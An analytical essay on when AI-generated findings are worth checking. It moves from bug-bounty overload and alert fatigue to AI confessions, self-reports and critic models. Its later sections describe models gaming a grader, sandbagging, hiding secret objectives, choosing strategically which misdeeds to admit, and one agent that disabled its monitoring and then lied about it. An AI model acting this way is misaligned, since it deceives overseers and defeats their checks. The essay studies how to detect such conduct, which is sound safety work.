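In theory, extra information can't hurt anyone who gets it for free and uses it perfectly. Good (1967) proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. If a is an action, x is the evidence and u(a) is the payoff, then:

average over x of [max over a of E(u(a) | x)] ≥ max over a of E(u(a))

The right-hand side is the average result of the best action chosen without the evidence. Someone who has the evidence can still take that action whatever x is, so choosing the best action for each x can't do worse on average.

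Suppose a program has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cost $50,000, and delaying it for a full inspection costs $1,000, so the team releases it at an expected cost of $500. If an AI flags 90% of flawed programs and 5% of sound ones, and the team delays only after a flag, the expected cost falls to about $109. If the AI flagged programs at random, the team would ignore the flags and the expected cost would stay at $500.

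This argument fails when people can't tell which reports to ignore. Suppose experienced researchers send a team 100 reports a month, 30 of them true, and the team has time for 100 checks. Then 1,000 AI-written reports a month start arriving too, 20 of them true, and they look just like the others. There are now 50 true reports instead of 30, but a team that checks 100 of the 1,100 at random will find only four or five of them. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) implies that a mixed inbox is never better than two separate ones, because anyone with separate inboxes could mix them.

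Ignoring a report can also be dangerous. Ellis explains that Bugcrowd and many others designed their queues so that nobody would ever dismiss a real vulnerability. A skilled person therefore reviewed every plausible report, which was practical only while plausible but wrong reports were rare. Obvious junk still takes little effort to close. In CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, says that AI tools tend to report speculative problems. He considers this reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" for a triage queue.

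### Real reports waiting behind false ones

When a team is close to capacity, false reports also delay the true ones behind them. Suppose five true reports arrive in each month of 20 working days, and the team checks all reports in order of arrival, taking one working day per check on average. If reports arrive at random and checking times vary widely, the average wait in days equals Bartolucci and Vivo's factor, u / (1 − u).

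| False reports a month | Hit rate | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 1 day |
| 11 | 31% | 80% | 4 days |
| 13 | 28% | 90% | 9 days |
| 14 | 26% | 95% | 19 days |
| 15 | 25% | 100% | grows without limit |

If false reports rise from 11 a month to 14, a real vulnerability waits almost a month instead of four days. With 25 false reports, the backlog grows by ten reports a month. After a year, a new report joins a queue of about 120 and waits six months. The hit rate is still 17%, well above a break-even rate of 2%, so the average report would be worth checking if the team had the time. An overloaded team has to hire people, speed up its checks or leave some reports unread.

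Dustin Childs of the security company TrendAI wrote in April 2026 that the number of reports it receives had roughly tripled, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. In the model above, tripling the reports takes a team that was busy 30% of the time to 90% and multiplies the average wait by 21. A team that was already busy more than a third of the time can no longer keep up.

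The most detailed public figures on overload are Microsoft's. Ellis relays them from a talk Joe Miller gave in October at Offensive AI Con, an invitation-only conference. Microsoft now receives about 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue does not exist.

Microsoft finds nothing to fix in 24% of reports and spends at least 2,400 hours a month on them, which is full-time work for about 15 engineers. Before the tenfold increase, it received about 1,000 reports a month. At an hour each, those would have taken 1,000 hours even if none had needed a fix, so the load has more than doubled. Ellis doesn't say how many reports were arriving when the share with nothing to fix peaked at 42%, so it's unclear whether the load has grown since then. If there were more than about 5,700 a month, Microsoft now gets fewer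 reports with nothing to fix than it did at the peak. The 24% may also include accurate reports of behaviour that Microsoft considers acceptable, so it isn't necessarily the share of false alarms.

Microsoft's publications support the trend but not these numbers. *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) attributes a steady rise in reports partly to AI but gives no totals. *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (April 2026) gives the number only as thousands a year. Miller's 10,000 a month would be 120,000 a year, and a tenth of that is 12,000, so the April description fits the period before the surge better.

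On October 20 Microsoft (2026) began grading reports as Complete or Not Complete. A Complete report needs clear steps to reproduce the issue, a reliable and minimal proof of concept, and an accurate technical analysis, and may earn a higher bounty. Microsoft's stated aim is for engineers to spend less time asking for missing information. The rule should also make false reports quicker to reject, because an engineer can run the proof of concept and see that nothing happens. But Microsoft still accepts incomplete reports, and somebody has to read each report to grade it.

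### The macOS flaw that Apple supposedly lost

In August 2026 several news sites reported that a serious macOS flaw had been lost among worthless AI-generated reports to Apple. The flaw was in Screen Sharing, a feature that lets people control a Mac from another computer. Bynario, a seven-person security company, had found it with the help of ChatGPT. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) cites an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000 for the flaw.

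In June, Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). Bynario had reached its limit and at first couldn't file its report, so Apple's reviewers hadn't overlooked it. Apple later contacted the company and investigated the flaw.

*A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (Fadilpašić, 2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-43760. The timeline in *No Country for Old Passwords*, by the security company Calif, shows that Bynario reported it before July 27 and that Apple released a fix on that day, a week before the headlines. Since the limit dates from June, it can't have delayed the fix by more than about eight weeks. An attacker also needed a password to exploit the flaw. A more dangerous flaw in the same program needed no password and did go unreported,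 but that was because the person who found it never told Apple.

The case is therefore evidence about the side effects of a limit, not about reviewers missing a real report among false ones. A limit on open reports ties how fast someone can report to how fast the receiver works:

reports per month = maximum open reports / average months a report stays open

Apple doesn't disclose its limit. If it were five open reports at a time, and reports stayed open for three months on average, a researcher could file 20 a year. Bynario found more than 50 potential issues in three weeks, which would take two and a half years to report at that rate. Bynario had sent Apple only eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 when it reached the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

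Such a limit encourages researchers to send their most serious findings first, but that doesn't help if they find something worse after using up their allowance. They can ask Apple to raise the limit for urgent findings, though someone at Apple then has to judge the urgency without the full report. The limit also restricts accurate researchers as much as careless ones. To deal with false reports directly, Apple can pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated AI submissions that the researcher hasn't validated.

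### How false alarms change the way people look

Even with enough time, people miss a larger share of real problems when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a task that resembles screening luggage by X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. They missed 16% when one picture in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did, and they gave up sooner when they rarely found anything.

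Specialists show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test mammograms into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test mammograms. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Most of the effect disappeared when Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers take back an answer they had just given. This suggests that many of the misses came from pressing the usual key too quickly. Checking a bug report also differs from a visual search, because the report gives the supposed location of the problem and the check takes much longer. The 30% may therefore be too high for bug reports. But a reviewer who has rejected fifty reports in a row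 has a similar reason to give up early on the next one, and Stenberg describes the burnout from having to say "This isn't real" many times a day.

The break-even hit rate rises with the share of true findings that checkers miss, so it isn't fixed if a low hit rate makes them miss more. A team could measure that share by occasionally adding a known true finding to the list. This may also keep checkers alert. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses with short practice sessions in which targets were common and observers were told whether they were right.

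An unreliable aid can also make people perform worse than they would alone. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies in which people did a task with an automated aid that sometimes erred. They fitted a line to the results and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. An ideal decision-maker would have ignored the bad aids and done no worse than without them.

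The 70% figure refers to reliability, the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including the many cases where it correctly raises no alarm. It doesn't imply that a list of findings needs a hit rate of 70%. The detector in the report's first table classifies 9,495 of 10,000 functions correctly, a reliability of 95%, yet its hit rate is only 15%. The 70% figure is also an average over very different tasks, many of which people had to do while busy with something else, so it doesn't give a threshold for an engineer who can spend an hour on each finding.

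Hospital software gives a better idea of how people respond to frequent warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding an alert is often right. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined a sample of overrides and judged 53% to be appropriate. Clinicians should probably have heeded the warnings in the other 47%.

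The number of alerts itself seems to affect whether people act on them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. The study was observational, so part of the drop may reflect sicker patients, whose visits trigger more reminders and leave less time for each.

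Companies that make bug-finding software set strict limits for this reason. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, pm215 (2026) recalls advice from the developers of Coverity, a commercial code analyser. They considered a false-alarm share (which they called the "false positive rate") above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. They also found that users reject a tool if its first few reports are wrong. With a false-alarm share of 20%, the first three reports are all wrong less than 1% of the time, but with a share of 80% this happens about half the time. So it may be wise to show new users the most certain findings first, even if less certain ones have a higher expected value per hour.

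*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes an even stricter limit of 10% for checks that appear during code review. The limit applies to "effective" false positives, which are warnings after which the developer takes no positive action. These include correct warnings that nobody understands, but not mistaken ones that lead a developer to clarify the code.

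These limits imply hit rates of 70% to 90%, far above a break-even rate of 2%. The break-even formula assumes that somebody will check every finding, but developers can stop reading a tool's output. Suppose a tool reports 100 findings a month, 20 of them real, and developers become so tired of false alarms that they read only a tenth. They will find two bugs. If a stricter setting reported 15 findings, 12 of them real, developers might read them all and find 12 bugs. A much lower hit rate is acceptable in a list that a security team has decided to work through than in a tool that interrupts thousands of developers.

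Using AI may also make people worse at finding problems without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the effect is real, a team that uses AI to find bugs could become worse at finding the ones the AI misses.

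### Fixing what isn't broken

A false finding does more damage if someone believes it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model gives wrong advice.

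In software, a developer who believes a false finding will change code that was correct, and the change may introduce a bug. Let a be the share of false findings on which developers act, and i the share of those needless changes that add a bug. If developers fix every true finding and all bugs are equally bad, a list removes more bugs than it adds when:

a × i < h / (1 − h)

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) found that roughly 15% to 24% of sampled bug fixes in large operating systems were incorrect. The table assumes that 15% of needless changes add a bug.

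| Hit rate | Highest tolerable a × i | Share of false findings on which developers could act |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | all |
| 10% | 11% | 74% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

At a hit rate of 10% or more, needless changes are unlikely to cancel out the benefit. At 0.5%, the list does more harm than good if developers believe just one false finding in 30. The assumed 15% is probably too high, because some of the incorrect fixes that Yin and colleagues counted merely left the original bug in place, and many needless changes only add a redundant safety test. But the formula leaves out the time spent writing and reviewing the changes.

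### The debate over Sashiko

In spring 2026, Linux developers argued about this problem on LWN while discussing Sashiko, an AI system from Google that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, explains that Google tested it on changes that human reviewers had accepted and that later needed a fix. Sashiko caught about half of the bugs. That sensitivity to bugs people had missed is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of Sashiko's comments are wrong.

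Another commenter, iabervon, replied that catching half the bugs wouldn't improve the code if Sashiko's other comments led developers to add twice as many. Developers may act on a wrong comment if it is convincing, although people usually assume they will ignore it. iabervon offered no measurements, but we can use the formula to calculate how often this would have to happen to cancel the benefit. If 100 changes contain ten bugs, and Sashiko catches five of them and makes 20 false comments, its hit rate is 20%. The harm would equal the benefit if a quarter of the false comments each led to a new bug.

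Paf thought the worry was overblown, having never seen Sashiko wrongly insist on a fix. Its mistaken comments were usually tentative and often concerned code that was hard to read. This is one user's experience, and it can't fully answer iabervon's concern, because a developer misled by a false comment doesn't notice that it was false.

The commenters also disagreed about whether false alarms have any value. pm215 called those from an automated tool "pure loss" because they take up time, while correcting a human reviewer at least teaches that person something. The developer pbonzini replied that a false alarm can show that the code needs a comment. In his example, Sashiko described a problem that was impossible at present but could arise if the code changed. Under Google's definition, such an alarm would count as useful if the developer added the comment. If a false alarm takes $25 of a developer's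 time but produces $10 worth of clarification on average, its net cost is $15, and the break-even hit rate for bugs worth $5,000 falls from 0.5% to 0.3%.

They disagreed mainly about how many false alarms a more capable tool may raise. In pbonzini's view, a tool that looks up related code and works out what variables mean could acceptably raise more of them than Coverity. But pm215 answered that a developer has to read, understand and dismiss a false report whatever tool it comes from, so a capable tool with many false alarms wastes just as much time as any other.

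A false alarm costs the same whichever tool raises it, but a true finding may be worth more from some tools than from others. If a simple analyser finds bugs worth $500 each and a check costs $25, the break-even hit rate is 5%. For a tool that finds subtle bugs worth $5,000 each, the break-even rate is 0.5%. This supports pbonzini's position as long as developers keep reading the comments. If they stop, as pm215 warned in an earlier comment, they will miss the valuable findings too.

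Paf says that Andrew Morton, a kernel maintainer with long experience of code review, thinks Sashiko is good enough to be mandatory. Making it mandatory would prevent developers from ignoring its true findings. But if they had to answer every comment, they also couldn't ignore a bad source, and Good's proof that extra information is harmless depends on being free to ignore it.

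## AI reports about its own conduct and risks

People can also ask an AI about its own mistakes, rule-breaking or dangerous plans, or have it look for flaws in another model's work. The answers are like any other AI findings, except that an AI reporting on itself may have a reason to conceal the truth.

As with a reported bug, people don't have to trust the AI if its report leads to something they can check. If an agent reports that it deleted a test its program kept failing, an engineer can look for the deletion in the project's version history in perhaps five minutes. If the engineer's time costs $100 an hour and learning of the deletion is worth $5,000, checking pays if more than one such report in 600 is true. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that verifying one fault a model admits is easier than finding every fault in its answer, which is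 a reason to expect such checks to be cheap.

Even an AI that rarely admits what it did can reveal behaviour that it repeats. If an agent breaks the same rule in every run and admits it in 5% of them, there is a 95% chance of at least one admission within 59 runs. Once someone confirms that admission in the logs, the denials from the other runs no longer matter. However, this calculation assumes that each run has an independent 5% chance of producing an admission. If every copy of the model hides the same thing for the same reason, more runs won't help.

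### How often models confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models admit misconduct more often. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after each answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

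Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Lying in the confession might also earn a reward half the time, but an honest account of how the model cheated is easy to write and verify, so it should succeed more often.

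OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of a different length, and the grader missed more and more of these failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

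Across its tests, OpenAI gives an average "false negative" probability of 4.4%. This is the share of all cases in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess. It isn't the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed, which also depends on how often the model misbehaved:

| Share of cases with misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour left unconfessed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 22% |
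| 10% | 44% |

According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from genuine confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. But the company designed the tests to make the model misbehave, not necessarily to give it a reason to hide the misbehaviour afterwards, so they are weak evidence about a model that has such a reason.

In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it mostly avoided false confessions even before training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say so clearly, except in a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). In most of the apparent misses on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the score at which it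 would not be deployed. That motive is much harder for people to check than the answers, which they can compare with a key.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and instructed it not to reveal it. When they asked afterwards, the model always denied having a secret objective. They then trained it on 770 short dialogues in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes incorrectly, and truthfully said whether its answer had been correct.

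After this training, the model falsely admitted to a secret objective in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines hit rate and sensitivity, rose from 0 to 0.98, implying a sensitivity of about 97%. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. However, the model was admitting to objectives it had been given, whether or not it had achieved them. It achieved them 45% to 100% of the time, so the hit rate would be lower if its admissions were treated as reports of harm it had actually done.

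In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) taught agents to file a report during the task whenever they took a step towards a secret goal. They tested three older models in 15 environments. The last column assumes that training didn't change how often the models succeeded at misbehaving, which Lee and colleagues found to be roughly true of GPT-4.1.

| Model | Successful and undetected before training | After training | Share of successes exposed |
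|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 78% |

The agents filed almost no false reports. They had learned from examples in which someone told them to misbehave, but they also reported themselves when nobody had told them to misbehave.

Asking a model how it would behave seems much less informative than asking what it has done. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' direct predictions about their own behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The models understated harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points on one benchmark. Asking them to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, but their answers still seemed to reflect knowledge of AI assistants in general. "Did you delete a test?" is therefore a better question than "Would you ever delete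 a test?", and its answer is easier to check.

Logs can show that an agent's answer is false, but they are reliable only if the agent can't alter them or switch them off. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something or avoid detection. In five of them, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. However, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports a more recent case in which an agent removed a monitoring connection and then falsely denied it.

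### AI critics of other models' work

A model can also report flaws in others' work. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers, mainly in code. To test it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a critic should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections. Critiques with more claims were more likely to identify the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false claim.

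McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

score = predicted quality + k × number of claims

A higher k selects longer critiques, which works much like lowering a cut-off. The researchers didn't know which k would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process at each setting. Adding a person gave a better trade-off than changing k. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

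They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, reviewers who read its critique found a serious one in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT's enrichment factor was therefore about four. At 50 minutes per review, finding one seriously flawed answer would take three and a half hours with CriticGPT and 14 hours without it. The true factor could be lower, because a persuasive critique may convince reviewers of a problem that doesn't exist and reviewers without a critique may overlook real problems.

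OpenAI's later code reviewer is accurate enough for daily use. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at the company changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This is only roughly a hit rate, since people sometimes act on wrong comments and ignore correct ones. When deciding which comments are worth showing, they count the damage from a false alarm as well as the time to check it. If c is the cost of a check, V the value of a correct comment and F the damage from a false one, a comment is worth showing when:

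p > (c + F) / (V + F)

If checking a comment costs $25 and a correct comment is worth $500, checking is worthwhile when more than 5% of comments are correct, assuming false alarms do no further damage. If each false alarm does $25 of damage, the threshold rises to 9.5%.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so the reviewer might overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Programmers acted on 46% of its comments on entirely AI-written changes, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that it is similarly effective on both, but these percentages don't measure how many flaws it missed. In a test on known flaws, giving the reviewer less computing power reduced the share it caught faster in AI-written code than in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as proof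 that the code is safe.

### Rare misconduct and very large stakes

The tests of confessions contained far more misconduct than ordinary use probably does. Companies also run agents on such a large scale that even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms for people to check. According to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's automated monitor reviews tens of millions of interactions with the company's internal coding agents.

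In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the trained model confessed with a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Half the runs had a secret objective, so these rates give a hit rate of 99%. If agents with the same rates carried out 10 million runs, and one run in 10,000 involved serious misconduct, they would make 970 true confessions and about 100,000 false ones, a hit rate of about 1%. At five minutes per confession, checking them all would take about 8,400 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about $870 per true confession. Discovering serious misconduct is probably worth much more than that.

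With 20 control runs for each of four tasks, though, the experiment couldn't distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. At 0.1%, the checks would take only about 900 hours.

Claims about AI misconduct can also have a low yield when they come from people. Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty*, a contest for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, received 295 submissions, of which nine (3%) won awards. The share of true claims may have been higher, since a contest can turn down accurate entries.

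The value of a true report is even harder to estimate than its probability. One confirmed case may reveal a fault that every copy of a model shares, and some people think that a capable enough AI could cause a catastrophe. The next table assumes that a check costs $100 and shows how the break-even hit rate falls as the assumed value of a true report rises.

| Assumed value of a true report | Break-even hit rate |
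|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

Under this rule, almost any report in the lower rows is worth checking. It's also nearly impossible to show that a source's hit rate is below such a low threshold. For a threshold of one in 10 million, that would take about 30 million false reports in a row, by the rule of three.

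These thresholds are too low for a team that has more such reports than it can check. Suppose the best report the team would otherwise check takes ten hours and has a one in 1,000 chance of being worth $1 billion, so each hour spent on it is worth $100,000 on average. Spending one hour on a different billion-dollar report is then worthwhile only if that report has at least a one in 10,000 chance of being true, which is a thousand times the threshold for a team with enough time to check every report.

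When reports have the same enormous value, the ranking by pV / t depends only on p / t, so the team can set priorities without agreeing on how much harm a catastrophe would do. The team must still judge which reports belong in the same class, and it shouldn't leave that to the AI, which can call a problem catastrophic without penalty. A better basis is the loss people could still prevent if they confirmed the report.

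### Warnings that no test settles

A log may show that an agent copied a file, but not why, and no log can show whether a warning about future AI systems is correct. *Training AI to do alignment research* describes the concern that AI systems will make reasonable points about such questions and people will have no idea whether those points are right. A commenter on the post finds that in mathematics and unusual algorithms, finding and fixing a language model's errors can take longer than doing the work from scratch. In such cases, the break-even success rate in the earlier model of trying the AI first would be above 100%, so even a perfect AI would not save time if people still had to check everything.

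The post suggests training an AI on questions whose answers people can judge and testing it on data it hasn't seen. For example, developers could withhold all data after 2020 and see whether the AI makes good forecasts or rediscovers important results. A good score would be a reason to take its other warnings more seriously. But the post acknowledges that this holds only if the AI still tries to report accurately where nobody can grade it.

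People can sometimes turn a vague warning from an AI into a checkable claim by asking what it expects to happen and under what conditions. If a model reports that it would cut corners when it thinks nobody is watching, researchers can test it with and without signs that it is being observed. If it cuts corners in 12 of 100 apparently unobserved runs and in none of 100 observed ones, they have good evidence of a problem, even if they never learn the motive.

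### When the AI chooses what to report

A model with aims of its own could choose which of its misdeeds to report, whereas a software bug has no influence over whether a scanner finds it. The model might admit many small faults to earn trust, hide a serious one among false reports, or leave it out. Current models may not be this calculating. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that they oversell their work and claim to have finished too early, but without a coherent disposition to deceive. A past hit rate is a reasonable guide to similar reports if most false ones come from carelessness or confusion, but a poor guide if the model reports honestly only when doing so doesn't hinder its aims.

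Keeping a separate record for each kind of claim makes it harder for a model to earn trust through trivial admissions. Suppose a model has made 205 reports of minor shortcuts, 200 of them true, and 20 reports of serious rule-breaking, one of them true. The combined hit rate is 89%, but the separate rates are 98% and 5%. A team that relied on the combined rate might act on the next serious report without checking it. A model's record on minor reports also gives little idea of how far to trust its first serious one.

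When there are too many reports to check, a serious problem may be missed among the false ones. Requiring the AI to cite a specific file or log entry for each report would make false reports quicker to reject. Keeping a record of false reports, as bug bounty platforms do, would also discourage a model from flooding the list if its aims depend on being believed.

A model that leaves something out gives people nothing to check. If π is the probability of misconduct beforehand, s the sensitivity of the AI's reports and f their false-positive rate, the probability of misconduct after the AI reports nothing is:

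π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The table assumes a prior probability of 1% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Share of misconduct that the AI reports | Probability of misconduct after silence |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 1.0% |

If a model reports nearly all its misconduct, the absence of a report is strong evidence that it behaved well. That evidence weakens as the reporting rate falls, and is worthless if the model never reports misconduct. The rate that matters is the one for models that have done something serious, which may be far below the average in tests. If the models that commit serious misconduct are also the ones that conceal it, a 97% confession rate among other models is irrelevant to interpreting their silence.

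Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A direct question, such as whether the agent changed any file outside its project, makes concealment harder because people can check a false "no" against the logs. But as Barak and colleagues note, a model may answer honestly and still not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) addresses such problems by using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond to an AI.

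Researchers can estimate how much an AI leaves out by planting problems for it to report. To test a critic model, they can have people insert flaws into another model's work, as OpenAI's contractors did. To test self-reports, they can put an agent in a situation where it often cheats, record what it does and then ask it about its conduct. If the agent reports 45 of 60 recorded violations, its sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 84%. This estimate could be much too high if the agent recognises the test and is honest only when tested, so the planted cases should look like ordinary work.

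Some experiments instead use models trained to say false things. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that such models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A detector that doesn't flag their false statements may not have missed a lie, because the model may have been mistaken.

Random checks of runs in which the AI reported nothing don't depend on its honesty, but they detect only fairly common problems. If 300 randomly chosen runs are clean, serious misconduct could still occur in 1% of all such runs. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, which is more than a team can check by hand. The team should therefore check more often where the AI had access to something valuable or dangerous. It should also keep some random checks everywhere, so that the AI can't predict which runs will be checked.
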